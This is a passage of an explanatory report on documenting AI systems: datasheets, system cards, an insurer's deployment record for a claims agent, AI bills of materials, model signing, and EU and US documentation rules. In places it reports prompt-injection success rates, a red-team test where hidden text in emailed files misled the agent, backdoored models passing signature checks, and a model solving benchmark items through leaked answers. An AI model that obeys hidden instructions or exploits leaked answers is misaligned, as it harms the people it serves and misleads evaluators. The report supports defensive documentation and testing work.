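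| Maintenance | A named owner adds 20 recent claims each quarter and keeps the old versions | "Updated as needed" |

Gebru and colleagues' form includes a question about errors and noise in the data. An honest answer for the insurer's policy records would have included the outdated repair codes, and the new payment check might then not have rejected four valid claims in the retest.

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. They also reworded questions that could be answered with a yes or no. On the advice of lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for facts instead, such as the exact wording of any notice to the people in the data. A deployer can use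 all of these methods in its own forms.

A datasheet should also record smaller decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explaining how gaps in the data were filled. If a clerk had once filled missing repair dates with the most common date, the claims assistant would treat those guesses as facts. The paper also recommends keeping any training dataset without a datasheet out of an organisation's registry. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that the original datasheet form already covers some security matters and needs only a few more questions. For the insurer, the most useful extra question would be who can change the data, because customers can edit some of the policy notes in the online portal.

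Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in datasheets, because the form is partly meant to make people think about the data they are collecting. They also state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### The provider's system card

Providers have much freedom over what they put in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 starts with the model's capabilities, then covers tests of the model's safeguards, its effect on users' wellbeing, its honesty, its safety as an agent, and its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

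The insurer should read the entry on prompt injection first. A useful entry gives the attack success rate for a stated kind of agent, with the number of scenarios and attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks might still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

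VentureBeat compared the equivalent entries for three models from late 2025 and early 2026, all since replaced. Anthropic broke down its attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by type of agent. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not show how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google called the model "our most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models without absolute rates. A buyer can do little with a relative improvement, because halving a rate could mean going from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%. OpenAI's card for the original GPT-5 mentioned more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, but these figures don't show what the testing found.

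An entry on capabilities should name the test, the settings and any doubts about the score. In a later edition of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered one result on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had flagged 11 problems that the model solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran them with the leaked answers blocked, the model still answered 8 correctly. Explaining even a small change like this helps readers judge how carefully the score was checked.

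Anthropic (2026) had already corrected the same card on 6 and 10 February. A deployer that relies on a figure from a system card should therefore note the edition's date as well as the model's name.

### Why the provider's card cannot describe the deployment

A provider writes its model card before the insurer has connected the model to any tools, data or customers, so two deployers can read the same card and face different risks. If a model follows hidden instructions once in a hundred attempts, the failure is a nuisance where the model can only draft letters, but causes losses where it can make payments.

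The Opus 5 card contains some direct evidence of the problem. Anthropic tested the model in its own chat product, claude.ai, where standing instructions include safety rules, and through the API without standing instructions. The model handled harmful requests better in claude.ai, in both single messages and longer conversations. The insurer rents the model through the API and writes its own instructions, so neither set of results describes the claims assistant. The browser result also comes from testing Anthropic's own software, whereas the claims assistant reads email attachments.

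Gebru and colleagues describe the same difficulty in electronics. A small variation in one component can seem trivial when the component is tested alone but have serious consequences in a finished circuit, so an engineer who has read the datasheet still has to test the circuit.

### The deployment record

The deployer has to write the rest itself. The closest thing to an official template is part of a list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a collaboration between the cyber security agencies of seven large economies. For the system as a whole, it includes the components, version, data flow and intended area of use. It has no separate entry for the person responsible, the fallback or the off switch. The group considered an entry for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help people judge the damage from a compromise. It left this entry out for now, partly because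 countries may handle the matter differently.

The insurer's own record could look like this. The details are invented, and the test results come from its red-team exercise.

| Field | The insurer's entry | A useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafts replies to claims for staff to send; pays claims of up to 500 euros | "Improves customer service" |
| Owner | Head of claims software and a named deputy, with phone numbers | "IT department" |
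| Model version | Provider's fixed version of 15 August 2026; provider withdraws it on 31 March 2027; system card edition of 2 September | "The latest model" |
| Standing instructions | Version 14, with its location and the name of the manager who approved it | "Standard prompt" |
| Data sources | Emailed documents (anyone can send them); portal notes (customers can edit them); policy records (staff only) | "Customer data" |
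| Tools and permissions | Search policy records, read only; draft email, cannot send; pay up to 500 euros a claim and 5,000 euros a day, which the payment function enforces | "Access to claims systems" |
| Test results | September 2026: hidden text misled the model in 31 of 200 attempts, with no wrongful payments; no wrongful rejections in 100 past claims | "Passed a red-team exercise" |
| Known faults | The model still obeys some hidden text, so the payment check must stay on; nobody has tested forged invoices for covered repairs | "None" |
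| Fallback | All claims go to staff; small claims then take two days instead of minutes | "Manual process" |
| Off switch | The duty claims manager or duty security officer can withdraw the payment permission alone, without asking anyone; last tried on 1 October | "Contact the supplier" |

The entry for data sources states who can write to each one, because outsiders can hide instructions in any source they can write to. The entry for permissions states what enforces each limit. A 500-euro payment limit that exists only in the model's standing instructions offers much less protection than one enforced outside the model, but the two would look the same in a careless record.

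"None" is the most harmful entry in the right-hand column, because an engineer who reads it might remove the payment check as unnecessary.

### Which entries expire when the model changes?

Mitchell and colleagues used two versions of the toxicity model to show how quickly a model card can go out of date. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". After its developers worked on the problem, the fifth version treated these terms much more evenly. Anyone relying on the old card would have guarded against a fault that had largely been fixed, and could have missed any new one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend updating the card with each release.

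| Entry in the insurer's record | After a change of model | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and system card edition | Wrong immediately | Replace both and read the new card |
| Test results | No longer evidence about the system in use | Repeat them before the release |
| Known faults | Old faults may have gone and new ones appeared | Retest the old ones, then try new attacks |
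| Standing instructions | Same text, possibly a different effect | Run the regression suite and reword if necessary |
| Payment limits | Still valid, because ordinary software enforces them | Confirm with a few attempts |
| Data sources and other permissions | Still valid, unless the new version has built-in tools | Check what the provider has added |
| Owner and off switch | Still valid | Nothing |
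| Fallback | Still valid | Make sure staff are ready on the day of the change |

The insurer should keep the old record and date it. In April, a customer may dispute a decision the assistant made the previous September, and an auditor will then need the record for the model that made it.

Providers often offer a general model name that always points to the newest version, as well as names for fixed versions. A deployer using the general name may have an outdated record without knowing it. The withdrawal date in the insurer's record gives the team a deadline for the next round of tests.

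### The AI bill of materials

A security team with hundreds of systems needs bills of materials that software can search, as well as deployment records for people to read. In the Microsoft operation described earlier, testers got in through an outdated media-processing component. If a supplier announces a fault in such a component, a team with up-to-date bills of materials can find within minutes every system that contains it.

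A bill of materials lists each component's name, version, producer, identifier and licence, and the other components it depends on. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software and can now also describe models and datasets. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner organisations, recommends accepting any widely used format that works with other tools.

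CISA's list has 17 data fields, applies to all software and includes nothing specific to AI. Under it, every new version of the software should have a new bill of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list for AI in May 2026 to supplement the general one. It has 50 elements in seven groups, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. The groups cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance figures.

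Friedman and Leiserson object that the G7 elements set no minimum because they are voluntary, and that some, such as "security controls", are too vague for companies to fill in consistently. They suggest a shorter starting list, which for a model would have the name, version, identifiers, licence, supplier, original developer and parent model, plus a code for checking the file and links to documents such as the model card. The parent model matters because many companies adapt an existing open-weight model, and if someone finds a backdoor in the original, everyone using a descendant needs to know.

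The shorter list seems better for documents that programs must compare. Engineers still need to describe security controls, but they can do so more usefully in a paragraph of the deployment record. Friedman and Leiserson also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation but not an AI bill of materials.

The documentation should also say what information is missing and why. CISA asks authors to distinguish between information they don't know and information they are withholding. The insurer doesn't know which datasets its provider used for training, so it writes "unknown". The provider does know, so it should write "withheld" if it declines to list them. A buyer can then press the provider for an answer instead of asking the insurer.

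Even a complete bill of materials leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that it can't capture how a system behaves at a given moment, especially when agents start up for one task, use borrowed authority and then disappear. Two claims assistants could have identical bills of materials even if one is allowed to pay out up to 500 euros and the other up to 50,000. The G7 group adds that a bill of materials does little for security until someone connects it to tools that look for vulnerabilities.

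### How does signing show that nobody has altered a model?

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model needs to know that the files are the ones the developer released. Looking at them won't help. As OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) explains, nobody can find malicious behaviour by inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A digital signature gives the deployer something to check:

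1. The developer's software calculates a hash of the model files, which any alteration would change.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. A public log records the signing, so that others can see who signed what and when.
4. The deployer's software calculates the hash again from the downloaded files, compares it with the signed one and checks who signed it.

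Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a free project that works this way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has standardized the signature format so that it does not depend on any one tool.

The check on the signer's identity is essential because an attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key, and both the hash and the signature will be valid. The tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the claimed identity as an input. Google (2023) says that a tampered model will either fail the check or be traceable to the person who signed it.

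A valid signature proves only that the files have not changed since that person signed them. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents, the backdoored model will still pass the signature check. Google therefore recommends adding a signed account of how the developer built the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to make records about models tamper-proof, as well as the models themselves. The insurer could sign its own test results in the same way, so that an auditor can tell whether anyone has edited them.

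Signing does little for a rented model, because the insurer never receives the files and has to trust the version name the provider reports. Running the regression suite every week would reveal a large unannounced change, but a small one could easily be mistaken for normal variation between runs.

### How much should an organisation publish?

The insurer's deployment record would be very useful to a fraudster because it lists the payment limits, the sources that outsiders can write to and the remaining faults. But customers have a fair claim to know that a machine reads their medical notes, and other companies could learn from the tests.

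Keeping a system's design secret usually protects it less than its owners hope. The insurer's testers and Microsoft's both learned a good deal about a system just by using it. But publishing the exact hidden text used in a working attack would save a criminal all the effort of finding it, without helping customers. An organisation can decide what to publish by asking, for each entry in its record, who needs the information and how much work it would save an attacker.

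Most organisations that document a model and its deployment end up with a public version and a restricted one. For example, an insurer's public page could explain what its assistant does, what data it reads, when a person reviews its decisions and how to complain. The restricted version would add the assistant's tools, limits, faults and detailed test results. The insurer's engineers, auditors and response team would have access to it, including a copy they could open if the main network was down.

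CISA's rules for bills of materials suggest how to make such a split without misleading readers. Access controls should not stop authorised parties from sharing information with each other or loading it into their security tools. Authors should mark what they have withheld and give readers a way to ask about it. A recipient may treat the document as incomplete if essential parts are missing.

Companies also withhold information for reasons other than security. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card need not reveal proprietary training methods, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can expose its owner to legal risk. If a company withholds a field "for security", the buyer should ask which attack the secrecy prevents.

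Friedman and Leiserson describe a compromise for such cases. A European company worried about privacy could ask its supplier to state formally that the training data met certain requirements, without listing the sources. The statement is more useful if an outside assessor has checked it, since a supplier making vague promises about itself has little reason to keep good records.

The two payment limits are the hardest entries for the insurer to place. A fraudster can find the 500-euro limit by sending a few claims of different sizes, but finding the daily cap would take ten successful claims of 500 euros in one day. Neither figure helps an honest customer much. The insurer keeps both in the restricted version and explains on its public page only that the assistant can pay small claims and that staff decide the rest.

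## What do laws and standards require organisations to document?

Laws and standards partly determine what the insurer documents and who may see it. The European Union's AI Act and several American state laws are binding. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, is optional, but outside auditors can certify compliance and customers can demand the certificate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance. American bank regulators' guidance on models is also formally voluntary, although bank examiners can ask for records.

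### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's most detailed documentation duty applies to systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and parts of products that EU safety law already regulates. The current text of the duty, in the European Commission's *Article 11*, requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must let national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) check whether the system complies with the Act. If another EU product law also applies, one set of documentation covers both.

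Under the Act, a company that builds an AI system around a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system, even if nobody else uses it. The insurer would have to write the file itself if its claims assistant were high-risk. The assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling. It would become high-risk if the insurer let it set premiums for health policies.

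The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents under nine points. They include:

- the system's purpose, version and relation to earlier versions
- its architecture, main design choices and any pre-trained parts from other suppliers
- where relevant, datasheets on the training data
- human oversight and cyber security measures
- expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people
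- foreseeable unintended outcomes
- the plan for monitoring the system in use

Annex IV is especially strict about testing, requiring the metrics and a description of the test data, along with test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The insurer's results table would not be enough without these records. Smaller companies may present the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. A business that only uses a high-risk system has less to write but must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

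These duties do not apply yet. The original deadline for most stand-alone high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Private companies' systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

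### General-purpose models

The insurer's rented language model falls under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for providers' duties. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

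The model's provider must prepare information for two kinds of reader. The AI Office and national authorities can request the first set. According to *Annex XI*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, this set includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence. Article 53 of the Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, expressly adds the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation.

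Providers must document more about models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable or influential ones. Better Regulation's *Annex XI* (2024) requires a detailed description of how the provider evaluated such a model, including the criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, the provider must also describe any internal or external adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

The second set is for companies that build the model into their own systems. The European Commission explains that these companies need to understand a model to integrate it and meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* therefore covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies and how it can interact with outside software. It does not list evaluation results, so these companies have a less clear right to them than the AI Office has. Article 53 protects trade secrets, but it also requires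 the information to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The insurer could use that requirement to ask for attack success rates, and its provider could dispute how much detail it owes.

A provider can prepare both sets with one form. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, describes the general-purpose AI code of practice that the AI Office published on 10 July 2025. The code's transparency chapter covers both annexes and includes a model documentation form, which shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but under the Act only harmonised European standards create a formal presumption of conformity. RiskTemplate therefore overstates the code's legal effect when it claims that following the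 code creates a presumption of compliance.

### State laws and federal purchasing in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. Another California law, in force since the same day, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

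New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's frontier law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a company that only rents a model to write a deployment record.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. This notice requires much less documentation than a technical file, but an employer can hardly give it without knowing which of its tools use AI.

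The federal government also requests documents as a customer. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying large language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to give feedback. A provider that publishes a thorough system card already has much of this. Other buyers, including the insurer, could put the same list in their contracts.

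### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that control how an organisation uses it. The standard requires records of risk assessments, impact assessments and internal audits. Its controls include technical documentation and event logs. An organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

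A certificate shows that an auditor found that this management system met the standard, but it does not certify the claims assistant itself. The standard requires the organisation to keep the results of its own assessments and monitoring, but doesn't prescribe particular attack tests or a pass mark. A customer who receives a certificate should therefore ask for the test results of the system it intends to use.

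NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems and document their intended purposes, test sets, metrics and testing tools. Help Net Security reports that both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for governance and documentation but lack specific technical controls for agents, such as checking the values an agent passes to a tool and logging prompt injections. This criticism comes from a briefing by a consortium that promotes its own standard for agents, so the consortium has an interest in finding the older texts inadequate. The criticism is still fair, because both texts are general and leave such details to the organisation.

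NIST has since drafted more specific guidance. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers one template for datasets and one for models. The comment period closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST says the revision that follows may be the final one. NIST then plans to submit the document to an American committee that can propose it as an international standard. The draft uses "shall" only for what a document needs in order to claim conformity, and the word has no regulatory force.

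The model template requires enough information to identify the exact model. Information on intended use, training and evaluation is optional, though a more detailed default profile recommends it. Results from tests in adversarial conditions remain optional under that profile, so a provider could publish a conforming document without reporting any attack success rates. The profile does require some practical facts, such as the date for withdrawing the model if the provider has set one.

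Amironesei and Dunietz exclude whole AI systems from their template because documentation at that level is less mature and there is little literature to base a standard on. The template does not even cover the filters that a provider runs on a model's output. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer system-level guidance when it commented on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST has also published a detailed outline for a companion standard on testing, which is less advanced.

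### What bank regulators ask for

In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that estimate loan losses. They asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and main assumptions. Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has two sentences on documentation, which say that adequate records support continuity, follow-up of recommendations, and repairs. It also says that an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of the bank's models.

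The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model, but not an AI agent that reads emails and makes payments.

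In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wanted the agencies to assess whether existing guidance was "fit for the future".

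On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners that does cover generative AI and agents. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes 16 components, which include:

- what each system may do and what it can access
- which decisions need human approval
- whether records are sufficient to reconstruct significant actions
- how the bank can suspend the system or reverse harmful actions

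The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, but they can learn from it what an examiner may look at. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli that, for every use of AI, banks should document the authorised purpose, the data and systems the tool can reach, the actions it can take alone and the decisions that need a person's approval. Polsinelli also recommends approval procedures for material changes. The recommended documentation is similar to the tools and permissions entry in the insurer's deployment record.

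Examiners had begun asking such questions before the framework appeared. In October 2026, a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), cited unnamed sources as saying that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks what limits they placed on agents and whether they could audit the agents' decisions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. A bank without good answers may not have broken any documentation rule, but it will struggle to convince an examiner that it controls its agents.

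### Where the requirements overlap

The table compares the main texts as they stood in November 2026.

| Text | Status | Who writes | For whom | From when | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Law | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and notified bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Required, with logs and signed reports |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Law | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 | Required |
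| AI Act, Annex XII | Law | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies building on the model | 2 August 2025 | Not listed |
| California's frontier law | Law | Developers of frontier models | The public | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk results, from large developers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Any organisation that adopts it | Its managers and auditors | Published December 2023 | Results of its own assessments and monitoring |
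| NIST's documentation draft | Voluntary draft | Provider of a dataset or model | The public | Released July 2026 | Optional or recommended |
| Bank model guidance | Voluntary guidance | Mainly large banks | Managers and examiners | 17 April 2026 | No set list |
| OCC's AI framework | Guide for examiners | Examiners apply it to national banks | Examiners | 4 November 2026 | Evidence that controls work |

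Laws and standards require much of the same information, so an organisation can write it once and share the relevant parts with each reader. The insurer's deployment record already describes the assistant's purpose, versions, data sources, test results and off switch. The insurer could use the test results in an Annex IV file if it added signatures and the underlying logs. The same results would give an ISO auditor evidence of monitoring, and a business customer could check them. The insurer could attach its provider's Annex XII information rather than rewriting it.

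Annex IV would still require much that the insurer's record lacks, such as the reasons for the main design choices and a description of the risk management system.

The overlap is weakest for tools and permissions. Annex IV requires the provider to explain how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems, and to describe human oversight and cyber security. A careful provider would mention the payment function under one of these headings, but Annex IV has no entry for what an agent may do without approval, how much it may spend or which component enforces the limit. Annexes XI and XII cover only models. NIST's draft excludes whole systems, and the G7 agencies left autonomy off their list for AI bills of materials. The OCC's framework addresses permissions directly, but only as guidance for examiners of certain banks.

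This omission matters because many organisations don't have the information elsewhere. In the briefing covered by Help Net Security, only 21% of executives reported complete visibility of their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. An organisation could therefore document its model at length and still be unable to list the actions its agent can take.

### Do the duties only produce paperwork?

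Critics say that documentation duties reward companies for good paperwork, whether or not their systems are safe. The duties are also hardest on small organisations, which have to cover the same subjects with fewer staff. Regulators have accepted part of this argument. The European Commission consulted the public, companies and a panel of smaller firms, and concluded that implementation problems could jeopardise key parts of the AI Act. The Omnibus then postponed the deadlines and let somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, use the simplified form that the original Act had offered only to small and medium-sized enterprises. The American bank agencies cited industry feedback when they replaced their 2011 guidance.

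Amironesei and Dunietz also acknowledge that documentation takes time and money and can delay a release. Long documents are harder to understand and keep current, and a process that exhausts an organisation's resources can compromise the documentation or even the model. They recommend matching the work to the organisation's size and capacity, recording facts as staff produce them, and dividing the writing among the people who know the subject. A dedicated coordinator can follow up on missing entries but should not have to write them all.

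Regulators keep the documentation duties mainly because other people need the information to do their own work. An authority, for example, cannot assess a system whose design and tests nobody has described. Amironesei and Dunietz add that writing a public document makes an organisation gather facts that would otherwise remain scattered among its teams. Many organisations, especially in industry, have also told NIST that a standard format would make documentation easier to write and read.

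These reasons make a stronger case for a signed test report, which gives an auditor someone to question, than for a general statement about cyber security. The Omnibus reduces the burden mainly by allowing more time and letting more companies use the simplified form, but Article 11 still requires the elements in Annex IV. For agents, a short mandatory list of permissions might help more than further description of the model, because an examiner could check each entry against the running system's settings.

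## Is the documentation complete in practice, and does anyone act on it?

What a document leaves out depends largely on who wrote it. Developers who share models online usually describe how they trained them but skip the limitations. Large AI companies tend to publish test results but keep their training data secret, while companies that sell agents advertise features and publish little about safety. Researchers have audited documentation from all three groups, but they have done much less to find out whether reading it changes what anyone does.

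### Cards for models that anyone can download

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing AI models, as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used software to identify each card's sections by keyword.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
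|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Popular models had fuller cards, yet more than half of the top 100 had no evaluation section. A keyword search also doesn't measure a section's quality. In the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production. Such disclaimers may protect developers more than they help buyers. Across all the cards, only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered unsuitable uses.

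Convenience seems to matter a good deal in what gets documented. Of the 639 model cards that covered environmental impact, 542 apparently got the text from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically.

These figures predate ChatGPT, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a newer audit of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% gave the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model produces a given output. The higher figures don't prove that cards have improved, because the sample was small and the categories were different. Both audits checked whether entries existed but not whether they were true.

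### Can AI write an accurate card?

If developers skip the sections that take effort, a language model could draft them. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model write cards for 48 popular models from their accompanying files and academic papers, then compared these with the existing cards. Of the 48 generated cards, 26 were entirely correct. The rest typically had an error in one section. Most errors were speculation or claims that the cited source did not contain.

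The generated cards differed most from the human-written ones in sections that require judgement, such as the one on caveats and recommendations. The academic papers contributed most to the cards' quality, and the technical configuration files added little.

This is a favourable test because Toma and colleagues chose well-documented models. They started from the 1,000 most popular on Hugging Face, and of the 926 with cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description. The software has much less to work from when a model has no paper. The comparison also can't detect false statements in the developer's own documents, since the generated card would repeat them.

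Drafts are still useful when nearly half of them contain an error, provided a knowledgeable person checks them. For the insurer's deployment record, software could copy the model version and payment limits directly from the running system, which is safer than summarising someone's description of them, but it could not decide what the fallback should be. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automated datasheets also applies to a team that only approves a draft.

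### Has disclosure by the large companies fallen?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Each company gets a score out of 100 for how many specified items it discloses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

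Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. They published many evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high score comes from that overlap.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the method changed between editions.

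| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Items scored | Original list | Original list | Revised list |
| Source of information | The researchers' own search | Reports from the companies | Reports from 7 companies, the researchers' search for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Much of the rise in the average score in 2024 came from companies disclosing information when the researchers asked for it. According to Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, companies that submitted reports released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025 several companies did not submit reports, and the researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Both changes would tend to lower the average.

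Some companies do seem to have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral lost 37 points and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6, which the revised list alone could explain. AI21 Labs is the clearest case because the evidence does not depend on scoring rules. The company published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

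Business buyers have some reason for optimism. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were much more open than the others. They earned about five times as many points on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. This may be because business customers ask more questions, but four companies are too few to be sure. Wan and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on how much effort a company put into its submission.

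### The gap is widest for enterprise agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, using information public by the end of 2025 and without testing the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
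|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information on testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each.

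Vendors of enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot had outside testers attack its Breeze agents but published neither their methods nor their results. Vendors may show customers more under a confidentiality agreement, so a gap in the index doesn't prove that nobody did the tests. But because of such gaps, the insurer couldn't compare products before it started negotiating.

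The two indexes can also give very different impressions of the same company. IBM had the highest score in the history of the model index, but its watsonx agent platform is one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent. How to stop an agent is one of the first things a responder would want to know.

The agent index does not show a trend, because the researchers changed both the facts they looked for and the rules for including a product. But Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about how developers manage the risks in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*.

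### Do people act differently when they have a card?

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on Hugging Face to test whether detailed model cards affect downloads. One of the researchers, who worked for the company, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that received no new card.

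The two batches gave different results. Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the other batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% in their comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and both three-week periods included the holiday. The small number of models is a more likely reason for the difference.

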